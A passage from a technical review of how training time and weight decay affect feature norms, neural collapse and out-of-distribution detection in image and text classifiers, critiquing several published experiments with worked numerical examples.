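For the variance, they write the part of each unfamiliar feature inside the subspace as a weighted sum of the class means, and assume that the spread of the weights across an unfamiliar class stays constant. If the class means double in length, the spread of the unfamiliar features inside the subspace doubles and their variance there quadruples. The perpendicular deviations shrink by the same factor as the perpendicular mean, so their variance shrinks by the square of that factor.

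### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is its definition of an unfamiliar class. Lanzillotta and colleagues count a class as out-of-distribution only if its mean feature is orthogonal to the class-mean subspace. The theorem assumes this at every step, without explaining it, and derives what happens to the part of the mean outside the subspace. Their networks show projections near zero for classes outside the current task, but the definition excludes a new class that resembles one training class. If a network trained on cars and ships is given images of vans, and their mean feature lies partly along the car direction, the theorem doesn't imply that this part will decay.

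In a collapsed network without biases, the definition is equivalent to equal average logits for all classes, so it can hold even when individual predictions are confident. Suppose every image of an unfamiliar class has a feature of norm 4 inside the subspace, with half the features pointing in one direction and half in the opposite direction. The class mean is then zero, which satisfies the definition.

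The argument that gradient steps don't change the perpendicular part also has a gap. The proof shows that the loss gradient has no component that changes *only* the perpendicular parts of the training features, but it doesn't rule out a step that changes the useful and perpendicular parts together. For example, if a single weight scales the whole feature vector, raising it to lengthen the useful part of the training features also lengthens the perpendicular part of every feature. If the gradient's outward push on this weight balances its weight decay, the weight stays constant and neither part shrinks. The conclusion does hold for a linear feature map, because K is then a multiple of the identity matrix and cannot move g_m out of the subspace, but in a deep network K is a full matrix and can do so. The proof also considers only training images, but the theorem applies the result to unfamiliar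 inputs.

The theorem's decay rate depends on the approximation J(x)θ ≈ h(x). For a homogeneous feature map of order k, such as k layers of ReLU units without biases, J(x)θ equals k times h(x) exactly, so the perpendicular part decays k times as fast as the theorem predicts. In a standard ResNet with batch normalisation, k is close to 1, because multiplying every gain and offset in the normalisation layers by c multiplies the features by c, while the scale of the convolutional weights cancels out. The theorem's rate is then about right if weight decay also acts on the gains and offsets, but the gains scale whole feature entries, much like the single weight in the counterexample.

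Given these gaps, the formula is a plausible estimate of how fast weight decay can remove the perpendicular part when the loss does not maintain it, but it is not guaranteed to hold for trained image networks.

### How long the decay takes

The half-life of the perpendicular part is about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. An epoch of CIFAR-10 at batch size 128 takes 391 steps.

| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in epochs |
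|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 69,000 | 177 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 13,900 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 693,000 | 1,773 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 139,000 | 355 |

These figures are for plain gradient descent, and momentum at the common setting of 0.9 cuts each half-life to about a tenth.

With a changing learning rate, the factors 1 − ηλ multiply together, and the part that remains is close to

exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates since t₀)

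Training length and weight decay thus affect the perpendicular part through a single product, weight decay times the summed learning rate, so doubling either factor has the same effect. Extra epochs at a very low learning rate add almost nothing to the sum. For example, with λ = 0.0005, 100 more epochs of CIFAR-10 remove about 86% of the perpendicular part at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 18% at 0.01. Many schedules cut the learning rate shortly before the network fits its last training images, so the terminal phase may shrink the perpendicular part only a little, even over many epochs.

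Training details such as momentum can greatly change how much of the perpendicular part remains. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 epochs with λ = 0.0001. Their learning rate fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve and restarted twice, averaging about 0.05. On six CIFAR-10 classes, which have 30,000 training images, the exponent for the whole run is about 0.7. Even if the terminal phase had lasted the whole run, plain gradient descent would have left half of the perpendicular part. With momentum of 0.9, the exponent would be about 7 and only 0.1% would remain.

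The decay is slow in Lanzillotta and colleagues' standard setting. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of 5,000 images and trained a ResNet-18 for the equivalent of 200 epochs on each, at batch size 64, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. That is about 15,600 steps per task, over which the theorem's factor shrinks the perpendicular part by only 14%. A much larger change in the features within one task would need another cause, although Lanzillotta and colleagues also found smaller norms with stronger weight decay.

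### Why the norm ratio levels off

The theorem describes the norm of the class mean, while a detector uses the norms of individual features. The formula in one corollary also covers only the mean of an unfamiliar class, although the corollary states that all inputs of that class end up at the origin. The mean squared norm of a set of features equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance, and the variance contains a term proportional to β_t. Unfamiliar features therefore keep some length as long as the training class means do.

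Suppose the familiar features have length 10 and lie entirely inside the class-mean subspace. The unfamiliar ones have a typical length of 3 inside it and a perpendicular part of length 8 at t₀. If the class means stay constant, the root-mean-square norm of the unfamiliar features falls as follows:

| Half-lives after t₀ | Perpendicular part | Unfamiliar norm | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
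| 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the gain comes in the first two half-lives, and the ratio never exceeds 3.3. Longer class means don't raise this maximum. If they double in length, the limiting norms become 20 and 6, and the ratio is still 3.3. Only a change in how the unfamiliar inputs project onto the class-mean subspace could raise it, and the theorem's assumption that the weightings have a constant spread rules out such a change.

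Familiar features may also have a perpendicular part, such as a vector that all classes share. By the same argument, this part decays at the same rate, so the familiar norm can also fall during the terminal phase. The norm gap may then shrink while the norm ratio rises.

The ratio can rise without weight decay, because the class means can keep growing while the perpendicular part stays constant. Doubling the class means has the same effect on the ratio as halving the perpendicular part. At a constant learning rate, though, the class means grow only logarithmically. Weight decay removes the perpendicular part exponentially, but it also limits the length of the class means. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe both effects of weight decay in a different problem, how well a network can still tell two forgotten classes apart.

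The decay affects only some detectors. In a collapsed network, the last layer's weight vectors lie inside the class-mean subspace, so the part of a feature perpendicular to that subspace contributes nothing to any logit. Removing this part shortens unfamiliar features, which can make the feature norm a better detector, but it doesn't change any input's maximum logit score.

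## Feature norms tracked during training

The proposed mechanisms explain why a norm gap should exist, but not when it appears or how the feature norms of unfamiliar inputs change while those of familiar inputs grow. Researchers can observe both by measuring the feature norms of held-out images as training proceeds, as Vaze and colleagues did in 2021 with their small convolutional network for six CIFAR-10 classes, using the other four classes as unfamiliar inputs.

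### One small network on CIFAR-10

The network has nine convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation, and averages its last activation maps into a feature vector of 128 entries. Vaze and colleagues also trained a version with only two entries, whose features they could plot as points on a plane. They trained both versions with weight decay. During each run, they plotted the mean feature norm of all test images, separately for known and unknown classes, and the mean norm of the last layer's weight vectors. They repeated these measurements with other strengths of weight decay.

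At the start of training, feature norms were similar for all images. They then rose substantially more for known classes than for unknown classes in both versions of the network. Vaze and colleagues point out that the weight vectors also lengthened despite weight decay, but weights that start well below their equilibrium length under weight decay can still grow toward it.

The two means started out nearly equal, so the norm ratio must have risen from about 1, and a uniform expansion of the feature space can't explain the growing gap. The smaller rise for unknown classes fits the idea that unfamiliar features lag behind, as Huang and colleagues found when they measured feature speeds on digits and clothing. The inward pull on uncertain images that Vaze and colleagues propose may have slowed the unknown features further, but it isn't needed to explain the curves.

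The perpendicular decay that Lanzillotta and colleagues derive cannot explain the gap in the two-entry version. Six class means in a plane span the whole plane unless they lie on one line, so the features in this network have no perpendicular part to decay. In the 128-entry version, the class-mean subspace has at most five dimensions, which leaves at least 123 in which such decay could add to the gap.

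The last layer has no biases, so the boundaries between classes in the plane are straight lines from the origin. Each class therefore occupies a wedge, and the feature norm is the distance from the wedge's tip. Vaze and colleagues plotted the test images at three points in training, with known classes in colour and unknown ones in black. As training went on, the features of familiar images moved outward, while images the network classified with low confidence kept smaller norms.

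However, six classes are crowded in a plane, which affects the scale of the norms. If the weight vectors are evenly spaced, neighbours are 60 degrees apart, and the logit gap between the correct class and its nearest rival is half the product of weight norm and feature norm. In five or more dimensions, the symmetric arrangement gives a gap of 1.2 times that product. The two-entry network therefore needs a product 2.4 times as large for the same logit gap, so its norms are not a guide to those of an ordinary network.

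Vaze and colleagues also tracked the AUROC of three scores while training the 128-entry network. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) was noticeably worse at detecting the unknown classes than the maximum logit score (MLS). The feature norm alone did "remarkably well". For scale, their fully tuned networks averaged an AUROC of 90.1% with the MSP and 93.6% with the MLS on the same benchmark, over five choices of the known classes.

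### What a rising mean can hide

The AUROC curve for the norm matters because the mean norms don't show how much known and unknown classes overlap. The mean for known classes also combines correctly and wrongly classified images, so it can rise with accuracy even if the norm stays constant within each group. Suppose that correctly classified images always have norm 10 and misclassified ones norm 5. The mean is then 8.0 at 60% accuracy and 9.75 at 95%, an increase of more than a fifth caused only by images moving from one group to the other. Separate curves for the two groups would remove this ambiguity.

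Accuracy and training time rise together in a single run, so longer training, better classification, or both could have caused the gap to grow. Separating these effects would require networks that reach the same accuracy after different numbers of epochs, or different accuracies after the same number. The learning rate also usually changes during training, so a norm curve may flatten late in the run only because the steps have become small.

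The curves also don't show how much the result varies between runs. In their main experiments, Vaze and colleagues varied the choice of known classes but used the same random seed each time. For the older MSP baseline on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC across those choices was 1.3 percentage points. The direction of the norm gap probably doesn't depend on the seed, but its size and the epoch when it appears might.

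### A norm difference without an outward push

Cross-entropy rewards longer features on correctly classified images, so it is natural to credit that reward for the gap. An older experiment suggests that a network can develop a difference in length without it. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, trained networks to predict word embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of words. Given a picture of a truck, the network had to output a vector pointing in the same direction as the vector for "truck". The loss was the cosine distance between output v and target e:

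d(v, e) = ½ (1 − v · e / (‖v‖ ‖e‖))

Multiplying v by any positive number leaves this loss unchanged, so its gradient with respect to v has no radial part. If an output already points in the right direction, increasing its norm does not reduce the loss.

Shalev and colleagues nevertheless used the squared norm of the output as their familiarity score. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 180 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. With a single word embedding as the target, this score separated CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.5%, and from the scenes of the LSUN dataset with 95.4%. The MSP of an ordinary classifier of the same design reached 97.2% and 91.3%. Closed-set accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.1% with the cosine loss and 95.3% for the ordinary classifier. The comparison changes both the loss and the score, so it's unclear which change improved detection.

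The familiar outputs must have become longer through the weights that all images share, or as a side effect of the training steps. The steps can have this effect because a finite step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it slightly, so a vector that training turns many times also grows. Dietterich and Guyer's missing-features explanation would also fit, since an image that activates few of the learned units leaves the last layers little to add up. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures the predicted word vector, which comes one layer after what is usually called the feature vector.

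The method did worse than its rivals in two settings, when networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to reject CIFAR-10 or LSUN images. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the classes. Their network labelled 56% of LSUN's bedroom images "bed" and another 18% "couch". These are reasonable answers, so large output norms on such images are hardly a failure of the norm as a signal. They also report that the method helps detect misclassified images from the known classes.

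### A gap produced on purpose

Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, also plotted norms over training, but they used a loss designed to widen the gap. They studied long-tailed training sets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Their version of CIFAR-10 has 12,406 training images, and its largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest.

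Their ordinary networks are a useful baseline because any gap in them arose without training for it. With plain cross-entropy on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the feature norm had an average AUROC of 71.0% over six unfamiliar datasets. On long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was 55.7% and 56.7%, not far above chance. Cross-entropy training evidently does not always produce the strong separation found in the network of Vaze and colleagues, which had six balanced classes.

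The new method adds a term to the classification loss that rewards length:

−log(1 + r)

where r is the norm of the feature of a familiar training image after it passes through a small extra network. The outward push from this term is 1/(1 + r). At r = 10 it is 0.091, or 0.045 after the weighting of one half that Shin and Chung used. The cross-entropy push on the confident, correctly classified image in the earlier example had already fallen to 0.00027 at norm 10. The added term thus keeps lengthening familiar features long after the classification loss has nearly stopped.

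Each training batch contains 128 familiar images and 128 unfamiliar ones from an auxiliary collection. The auxiliary images have no loss of their own and affect training only through the batch normalisation layers, which use averages over both groups. The last of these layers subtracts the shared mean, and the ReLU units after it set everything below that mean to zero. As the added term pushes the familiar values above the mean, the unfamiliar ones end up below it. After training, about 66% of the feature entries were active for familiar test images and 2% for unfamiliar ones.

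Shin and Chung tracked the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images in both the training and the test data. The trained network had these means:

| Images | Mean feature norm |
|---|---|
| Familiar, training | 65.1 |
| Familiar, test | 45.9 |
| Auxiliary, training | 2.5 |
| House numbers, test | 0.9 |

The ratio of mean feature norms on test images is about 49, but a large ratio does not guarantee accurate detection. A threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers also flags 11% of the familiar images, and this figure is 56% when the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100. Changing the mix within each batch showed the problem even more clearly. With 32 auxiliary images per batch, the mean norms were 36.6 for familiar images and 2.6 for unfamiliar ones. With 512, they were 64.1 and 0.45. The ratio rose tenfold, from 14 to 142, while the average AUROC rose only from 91.9% to 93.0%.

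Lengthening the familiar features was not enough by itself. Without auxiliary pictures, the same added loss gave an AUROC of only 75.6%, against 92.9% with them. Replacing the auxiliary set with random crops of the training images, each covering 5% to 25% of the picture, gave 83.6%. Unfamiliar features probably grew along with the familiar ones when nothing constrained their length, as one would expect when the same weights produce both.

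Penalising the length of unfamiliar features directly also worked less well. With this penalty in place of the reward for familiar images, the mean norms were 28.8 and 14.6 and the AUROC was 82.7%. Shin and Chung explain that the penalty applies after the small extra network, so training can lower it by moving unfamiliar features into directions that the network discards, without shortening them.

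These curves are evidence of what training can do to the norm when it is designed to change it, so they don't count as a second observation of the spontaneous gap that Vaze and colleagues reported. Even the deliberate gap was weak for similar classes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the norm had an AUROC of 80.2% for distant datasets but 62.6% for near ones, where the MSP did better at 64.8%. Shin and Chung suggest that a dog shown to such a network activates features of foxes, raccoons and otters together, which makes its feature long but splits its probability among several classes.

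### Activations in fully trained networks

Later measurements on larger networks cover only the end of training. In 2026, Hassan and colleagues compared the average activation of each feature-vector entry in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 between familiar ImageNet images and unfamiliar photographs of textures. Most entries had higher averages for the familiar images, and the researchers report the same trend for other networks and datasets.

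This doesn't establish a norm gap, because a higher average entry doesn't guarantee a larger norm. The feature (2, 2, 2, 2) has an average entry of 2 and a norm of 4, while (5, 0, 0, 0) has a lower average, 1.25, and a higher norm, 5. Unfamiliar images with a few very strong activations could therefore have large feature norms despite low averages. Still, in a network with ReLU units, where no entry is negative, higher values in most entries make a norm gap likely.

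Averaging over the image may also hide part of the difference. In an activation map with 49 positions, a response of 9.8 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same mean as a response of 0.2 everywhere. Hassan and colleagues found that the maximum of each map separated familiar from unfamiliar images more widely than its mean did, in the ResNet-50 and in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

In EfficientNet-B0, a newer design than the ResNets, the mean activations separated ImageNet photographs from textures poorly, but the maximum and the spread within each map separated them clearly. Hassan and colleagues attribute the weakness of older detection methods on such networks partly to SiLU and GELU, smoother activation functions that have replaced ReLU. Their control experiment supports this only weakly. They trained ResNet-18 networks with each function and scored images by energy, a smooth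 version of the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 95.8% with SiLU and 96.0% with GELU, against 94.1% with ReLU. On CIFAR-100 ReLU did best, with 83.2%, against 80.6% for SiLU and 82.9% for GELU. These differences are too small to account for the fall from 87.0% on the ResNet-50 to 75.6% on EfficientNet-B0, so something else in the newer network's design or training probably matters more.

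## Detection of unfamiliar inputs at early and late checkpoints

Detection of unfamiliar inputs may not keep improving during training, even if the mean feature norm of familiar images rises throughout. In 2022 and 2023, several groups measured detection at checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training. They found that detection was best well before the end of training.

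### A middle stage that beats the final one

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. (This is a different Zhu group from the one that analysed the unconstrained-features model.) They scored images by energy, the smooth version of the maximum logit, and measured the false acceptance rate. This rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower rate is better.

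On three unfamiliar datasets, the false acceptance rate fell until about epoch 60 and then rose. Test accuracy kept improving and test loss kept falling after epoch 60, so the rise was not ordinary overfitting. Between epochs 60 and 100, the network became more confident on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and their energy scores overlapped more.

Zhu and colleagues report that the best checkpoint also beat the last one under other learning-rate schedules, with a different network and on CIFAR-100. This is weaker evidence than the curves, because the best of many checkpoints can never be worse than the last, even if detection only fluctuates at random. The steady rise in false acceptances that the curves show over 40 epochs is harder to explain by chance.

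They then tried to return finished networks to the middle stage. They deleted a small random share of the weights in a copy of each network and recorded the copy's training loss. Then they fine-tuned the intact network toward that loss, raising its own loss when it was below that target and lowering it when it was above it. The table shows the results with the energy score, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets.

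| Network and familiar dataset | Version | AUROC | False acceptance rate | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | Final | 92.1% | 42.7% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | Tuned back | 93.7% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10 | Final | 87.7% | 58.5% | 93.9% |
| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10 | Tuned back | 91.7% | 40.4% | 92.7% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | Final | 76.3% | 78.5% | 74.9% |
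| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | Tuned back | 76.2% | 74.1% | 64.6% |

WRN-40-4 is a 40-layer wide residual network. The figures come from retuned networks rather than the middle checkpoints, so they only indirectly show how good the middle stage was. On ImageNet, the same treatment raised a ResNet-50's AUROC from 82.8% to 84.7%.

The benefit depends on the measure and on the unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the AUROC didn't improve, and accuracy fell by ten points. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC rose from 87.5% to 91.3% on textures but fell from 89.0% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100, whose classes and picture style are much closer to CIFAR-10's. The middle stage may therefore help more with detecting images from unfamiliar sources than with detecting new classes in a familiar style.

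### Atypical images and shared features

Zhu and colleagues attribute the late decline to the network memorising atypical examples. The network still misclassified some training images at epoch 60 and learned them only later. Many of these were unusual members of their class, and its predictions for them were uncertain. After it learned them, its features for familiar images were more scattered. The researchers also tuned networks separately on typical and atypical images, and concluded that continued training on the atypical ones can harm detection.

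The radial gradient suggests how the feature norm could be involved. While a network still misclassifies some atypical images, the loss can pull their features strongly inward, which limits the growth of other features that depend on the same weights. Once the network has learned the atypical images, this pull disappears and the shared weights can lengthen all features, including those of unfamiliar images that resemble the atypical ones. This is an inference, because energy depends on both norm and direction, and Zhu and colleagues did not track the norm separately.

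Fine-tuning a network back to a higher training loss also doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting atypical images. The loss can rise simply because all the logits shrink. When the logits are large, uniform shrinking alone would hardly change the ranking of images by energy, so it can't explain the better AUROC on CIFAR-10. But fine-tuning could have changed the features in ways other than removing what the network had memorised.

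Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, found a similar decline in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with scenes from LSUN as unfamiliar images. The AUROC rose at first as training and test error fell, then dropped as training error approached zero, even though test error was still falling. They attribute the decline to features that help classification slightly but also occur in unfamiliar images.

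Their mathematical example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One special feature has mean +1 or −1 on familiar inputs, according to the class, and mean zero on unfamiliar ones. A further d common features have mean ±η on both kinds of input. All features have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best classifier of familiar inputs uses the logit

f(x) = x₁ + η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

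For inputs with positive means, the mean logit is 1 + dη² if the input is familiar and dη² if it is unfamiliar. The standard deviation of the logit is σ√(1 + dη²) for both. Adding common features leaves a gap of 1 between the means, but the noise around them grows. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, using |f(x)| as the score of familiarity gives these results:

| Common features d | Mean logit, familiar | Mean logit, unfamiliar | Classification error | AUROC |
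|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 7.9% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 6 | 5 | 0.7% | 61.3% |

The AUROC rises and then falls while the classification error keeps falling, as in the trained network. However, the example assumes that unfamiliar inputs share the common features at full strength. It also varies the number of features rather than the length of training, so it shows that such a decline in AUROC is possible without showing that this is what happens in image networks.

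### One model over time and different models

The middle-stage result seems to conflict with reports by Vaze and colleagues and others that more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better. Zhu and colleagues reply that those reports compare different finished models, whereas their own study compares stages of one model. Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that late in training, network A's accuracy rises from 90% to 94% while its AUROC falls from 93% to 92%, and network B's accuracy rises from 93% to 97% while its AUROC falls from 96% to 95%. Late training makes detection worse in both networks, but B finishes with both higher accuracy and better detection than A.

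The paper's comparison of models gives little support to the correlation between detection and accuracy. At the end of training, DenseNet-101 had an AUROC 4.4 points higher than WRN-40-4, but their accuracies were 94.01% ± 0.08 and 93.86% ± 0.19, respectively. Such a small difference can't plausibly explain the gap in AUROC, which more likely comes from some other property of the two designs.

Across different models, too, detection can worsen as accuracy improves. Cheng and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks of several widths. Accuracy rose steadily with width, while AUROC first rose and then fell. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, weakened the late decline. The relation between accuracy and detection therefore depends on whether the network becomes more accurate through extra width, extra training or a better design.

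### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Cheng and colleagues found that, after the decline, the ResNet-18's AUROC could differ sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, even though test accuracy barely changed late in training. A single late measurement, or a comparison of two training lengths based on one run each, may therefore be misleading.

To find the cause, they moved the final weights a small distance in random directions, ten times, and measured detection again. These small changes made the AUROC vary sharply. Accuracy can be much steadier because a small change in a logit alters the predicted label only if another class overtakes the top one. The AUROC compares scores between images, so it can change even when all the labels stay the same.

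The instability also appeared with energy and with ODIN, a method that slightly perturbs the image and divides the logits by a large temperature T before the softmax. At high temperature, the top probability among K classes is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − mean logit) / (KT)

so ODIN's ranking, like that of energy, depends on the feature norm. Swings in these scores could come from changes in norm, direction or both.

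Averaging the weights of many late checkpoints smoothed the AUROC curve, but the averaged network still showed the earlier decline. The decline and the swings are therefore at least partly separate problems, since averaging reduces random variation between checkpoints but doesn't remove a trend they share. Cheng and colleagues call the method an exponential moving average, but their update rule gives equal weight to every checkpoint after the starting epoch.

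Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy does not reliably find the best detector. When Zhu and colleagues used accuracy to stop training early, the DenseNet-101 with the energy score had an AUROC of 92.75%, compared with 92.72% for the network trained to the end. On the WRN-40-4, early stopping raised the AUROC from 87.7% to 88.1% but also raised the false acceptance rate from 58.5% to 67.6%. The two measures can disagree because the false acceptance rate depends on one threshold, while the AUROC uses the whole ranking.

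### Longer fine-tuning of text classifiers

Text classifiers show a similar decline with longer training. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts or questions. They then tested how well the models detected texts from other datasets. They saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and repeated each run with three random seeds.

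The models had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss had not risen by 20,000. Yet longer training made detection worse in every combination of model and score except RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC worsened less than the false alarm rate, the share of familiar texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early if detection matters.

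They used four scores: the maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy, the Mahalanobis distance and a statistical depth. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature lies from a class mean, giving more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. The depth score averages a text's features over all layers and measures how central the result is among training texts with the predicted label. Both of these scores depend on a feature's direction as well as its length, so a longer feature can look more or less familiar.

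These results are therefore weak evidence about the norm gap. Each layer of these language models also ends with a normalisation step that limits how much the length of its output can vary. The Mahalanobis score uses the last layer's output, so its decline on BERT and DistilBERT probably comes mostly from changes in direction. Fine-tuning also starts from features learned on vast amounts of general text. Some of these features may help to recognise unfamiliar inputs and may fade as the model specialises.

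### Orthogonality in the terminal phase

The decline in the image networks began before they had fitted all their training images. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, followed networks further into the terminal phase and measured the directions of their features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) for 6,000 steps, about 15 passes through the data. At regular intervals, they computed

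average over classes c of |cos(μ_c, μ_unfamiliar)|

where μ_c is the mean feature of class c and μ_unfamiliar is the mean feature of an unfamiliar dataset, either CIFAR-100 or house numbers. A value of zero means that the unfamiliar mean is at right angles to every class mean.

In both networks, the measure fell toward low values as training went on. High dimensionality alone doesn't explain this, because the features of a ResNet-18 have no negative entries, and even two long vectors of independent half-normal numbers (normal numbers with the minus signs removed) have a cosine of about 0.64. For the cosine to approach zero, the class means and the unfamiliar mean must have their large values in mostly different entries of the feature vector.

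In a collapsed network, an unfamiliar feature orthogonal to all the class means is also orthogonal to all the weight vectors. Its cosine with each weight vector is therefore zero, so whatever the feature's length, every logit equals its bias, or zero if there are no biases.

For example, suppose every weight vector has norm 1 and there are no biases. A familiar feature of norm 10 that points along its class's weight vector has a logit of 10. An unfamiliar feature of norm 10 at 84 degrees to the nearest weight vector has a maximum logit of about 1. The maximum logit score (MLS) separates the two, but their feature norms are the same. Good detection with MLS at a late checkpoint is therefore not evidence of a large norm gap.

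Ben Ammar and colleagues built a detector on this geometry. They find the main directions in which the training features vary, which in a collapsed network are those of the class-mean subspace, and use the score

NECO(x) = length of the part of h(x) in those directions / ‖h(x)‖

Doubling a feature leaves this score unchanged. The version for transformers, however, multiplies the score by the maximum logit, which makes it depend on the feature's norm.

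The finished ResNet-18 gave these AUROCs:

| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | NECO | MLS | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.9% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 88.6% | 77.2% | 77.3% |

Direction alone can thus be a strong signal, particularly when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones, as house numbers are. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it was worse than the MLS at rejecting CIFAR-10 images, which are more similar.

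The curves track only the angle and the table covers only finished networks, so neither shows that detection improved as orthogonality increased. The orthogonality measure also uses the mean of a whole unfamiliar dataset. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that this mean has a NECO score of zero under full collapse and orthogonality, but they note that the proof doesn't cover every unfamiliar image.

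The mean feature of an unfamiliar dataset can be orthogonal to the class means even when the detector accepts many of the dataset's images. Suppose that 80% of unfamiliar features are orthogonal to the class means and the other 20% point along class directions, divided equally among the ten classes. If the class means average to zero, the 20% cancel out and the unfamiliar mean is orthogonal. But if those features have the same norm as familiar ones, their images get about the same MLS as familiar images. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even as the unfamiliar mean becomes more orthogonal.

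The angle also depends on the part of the feature perpendicular to the class-mean subspace. According to a theorem by Lanzillotta and colleagues, weight decay may shrink this part in the terminal phase. Suppose the unfamiliar mean has length 1 inside the subspace and a perpendicular part of length 10. If the perpendicular part halves and the rest stays the same, the largest possible cosine with a class direction rises from about 0.10 to 0.20. The features are then shorter but less orthogonal to the class directions, so the norm could become a better detector while NECO becomes a worse one.

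### Forced compactness

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each training feature and the centre of its class. CenterLoss tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs fell from 94.8% to 93.7%.

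| Unfamiliar images | AUROC without CenterLoss | AUROC with CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 99.8% |

This comparison used one random seed. Ray repeated only the CenterLoss version, whose average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The single result without CenterLoss is above all five, which suggests a real effect. But if runs without CenterLoss vary as much, the difference between single runs of the two versions has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the reported loss of detection.

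The experiment also provides little evidence about the feature norm, because Ray scales the features to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis distance and the highest cosine with a class mean. A small network combines these two scores with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across the classes. Only the entropy retains any information about the norm. Ray trained this network partly on house numbers and noise, so two of the three test sets resemble images it had already learned to reject.

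Ray suggests that tight classes leave less room between clusters or distort the covariance matrix, the table of feature variances and correlations used by the Mahalanobis distance. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the tripled ratio, which means classes were further apart relative to their width. The covariance explanation is more plausible. If training features hardly vary in some directions, the Mahalanobis distance weights those directions very heavily, and small accidental deviations can distort the score. This would be a weakness of the distance rather than of feature length.

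Ordinary late training with cross-entropy and training with CenterLoss both make classes compact, but they affect feature length differently. Cross-entropy favours long features once the network classifies its training images correctly. CenterLoss favours short ones, because halving every feature and every class centre cuts its penalty to a quarter, even though the classes are no tighter relative to the distance between them. CenterLoss also does not directly require the symmetric arrangement of class means found in neural collapse.

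Ray's networks also probably never reached the terminal phase. They trained for at most 40 epochs, with early stopping, and reached about 93% accuracy, whereas the ResNet-18 of Cheng and colleagues reached 95.0%. Ray also used label smoothing, under which longer features stop lowering the loss once the logit gap is large enough. The loss of detection under CenterLoss therefore concerns compactness imposed early in training, and it doesn't show whether hundreds of ordinary epochs past zero training error would do the same harm.

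## Experiments that vary weight decay

Weight decay is easier to isolate than training time, because researchers can change its strength λ and keep the other settings fixed. Their experiments have measured feature norms, neural collapse and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. No published study appears to report the norm gap, the norm ratio and the AUROC of the norm together across a range of λ, so conclusions about the effect on the gap rest partly on inference.

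### Four strengths on six CIFAR-10 classes

Vaze and colleagues came closest in 2021. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes for 200 epochs at four strengths of weight decay. They measured norms and detection but not collapse. For each strength they plotted the mean feature norms of known and unknown test images, and gave the final accuracy and AUROC:

| λ | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
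| 0 | 94.98% | 89.10% |
| 0.0001 | 95.95% | 89.47% |
| 0.001 | 94.60% | 87.70% |
| 0.01 | 29.80% | 49.81% |

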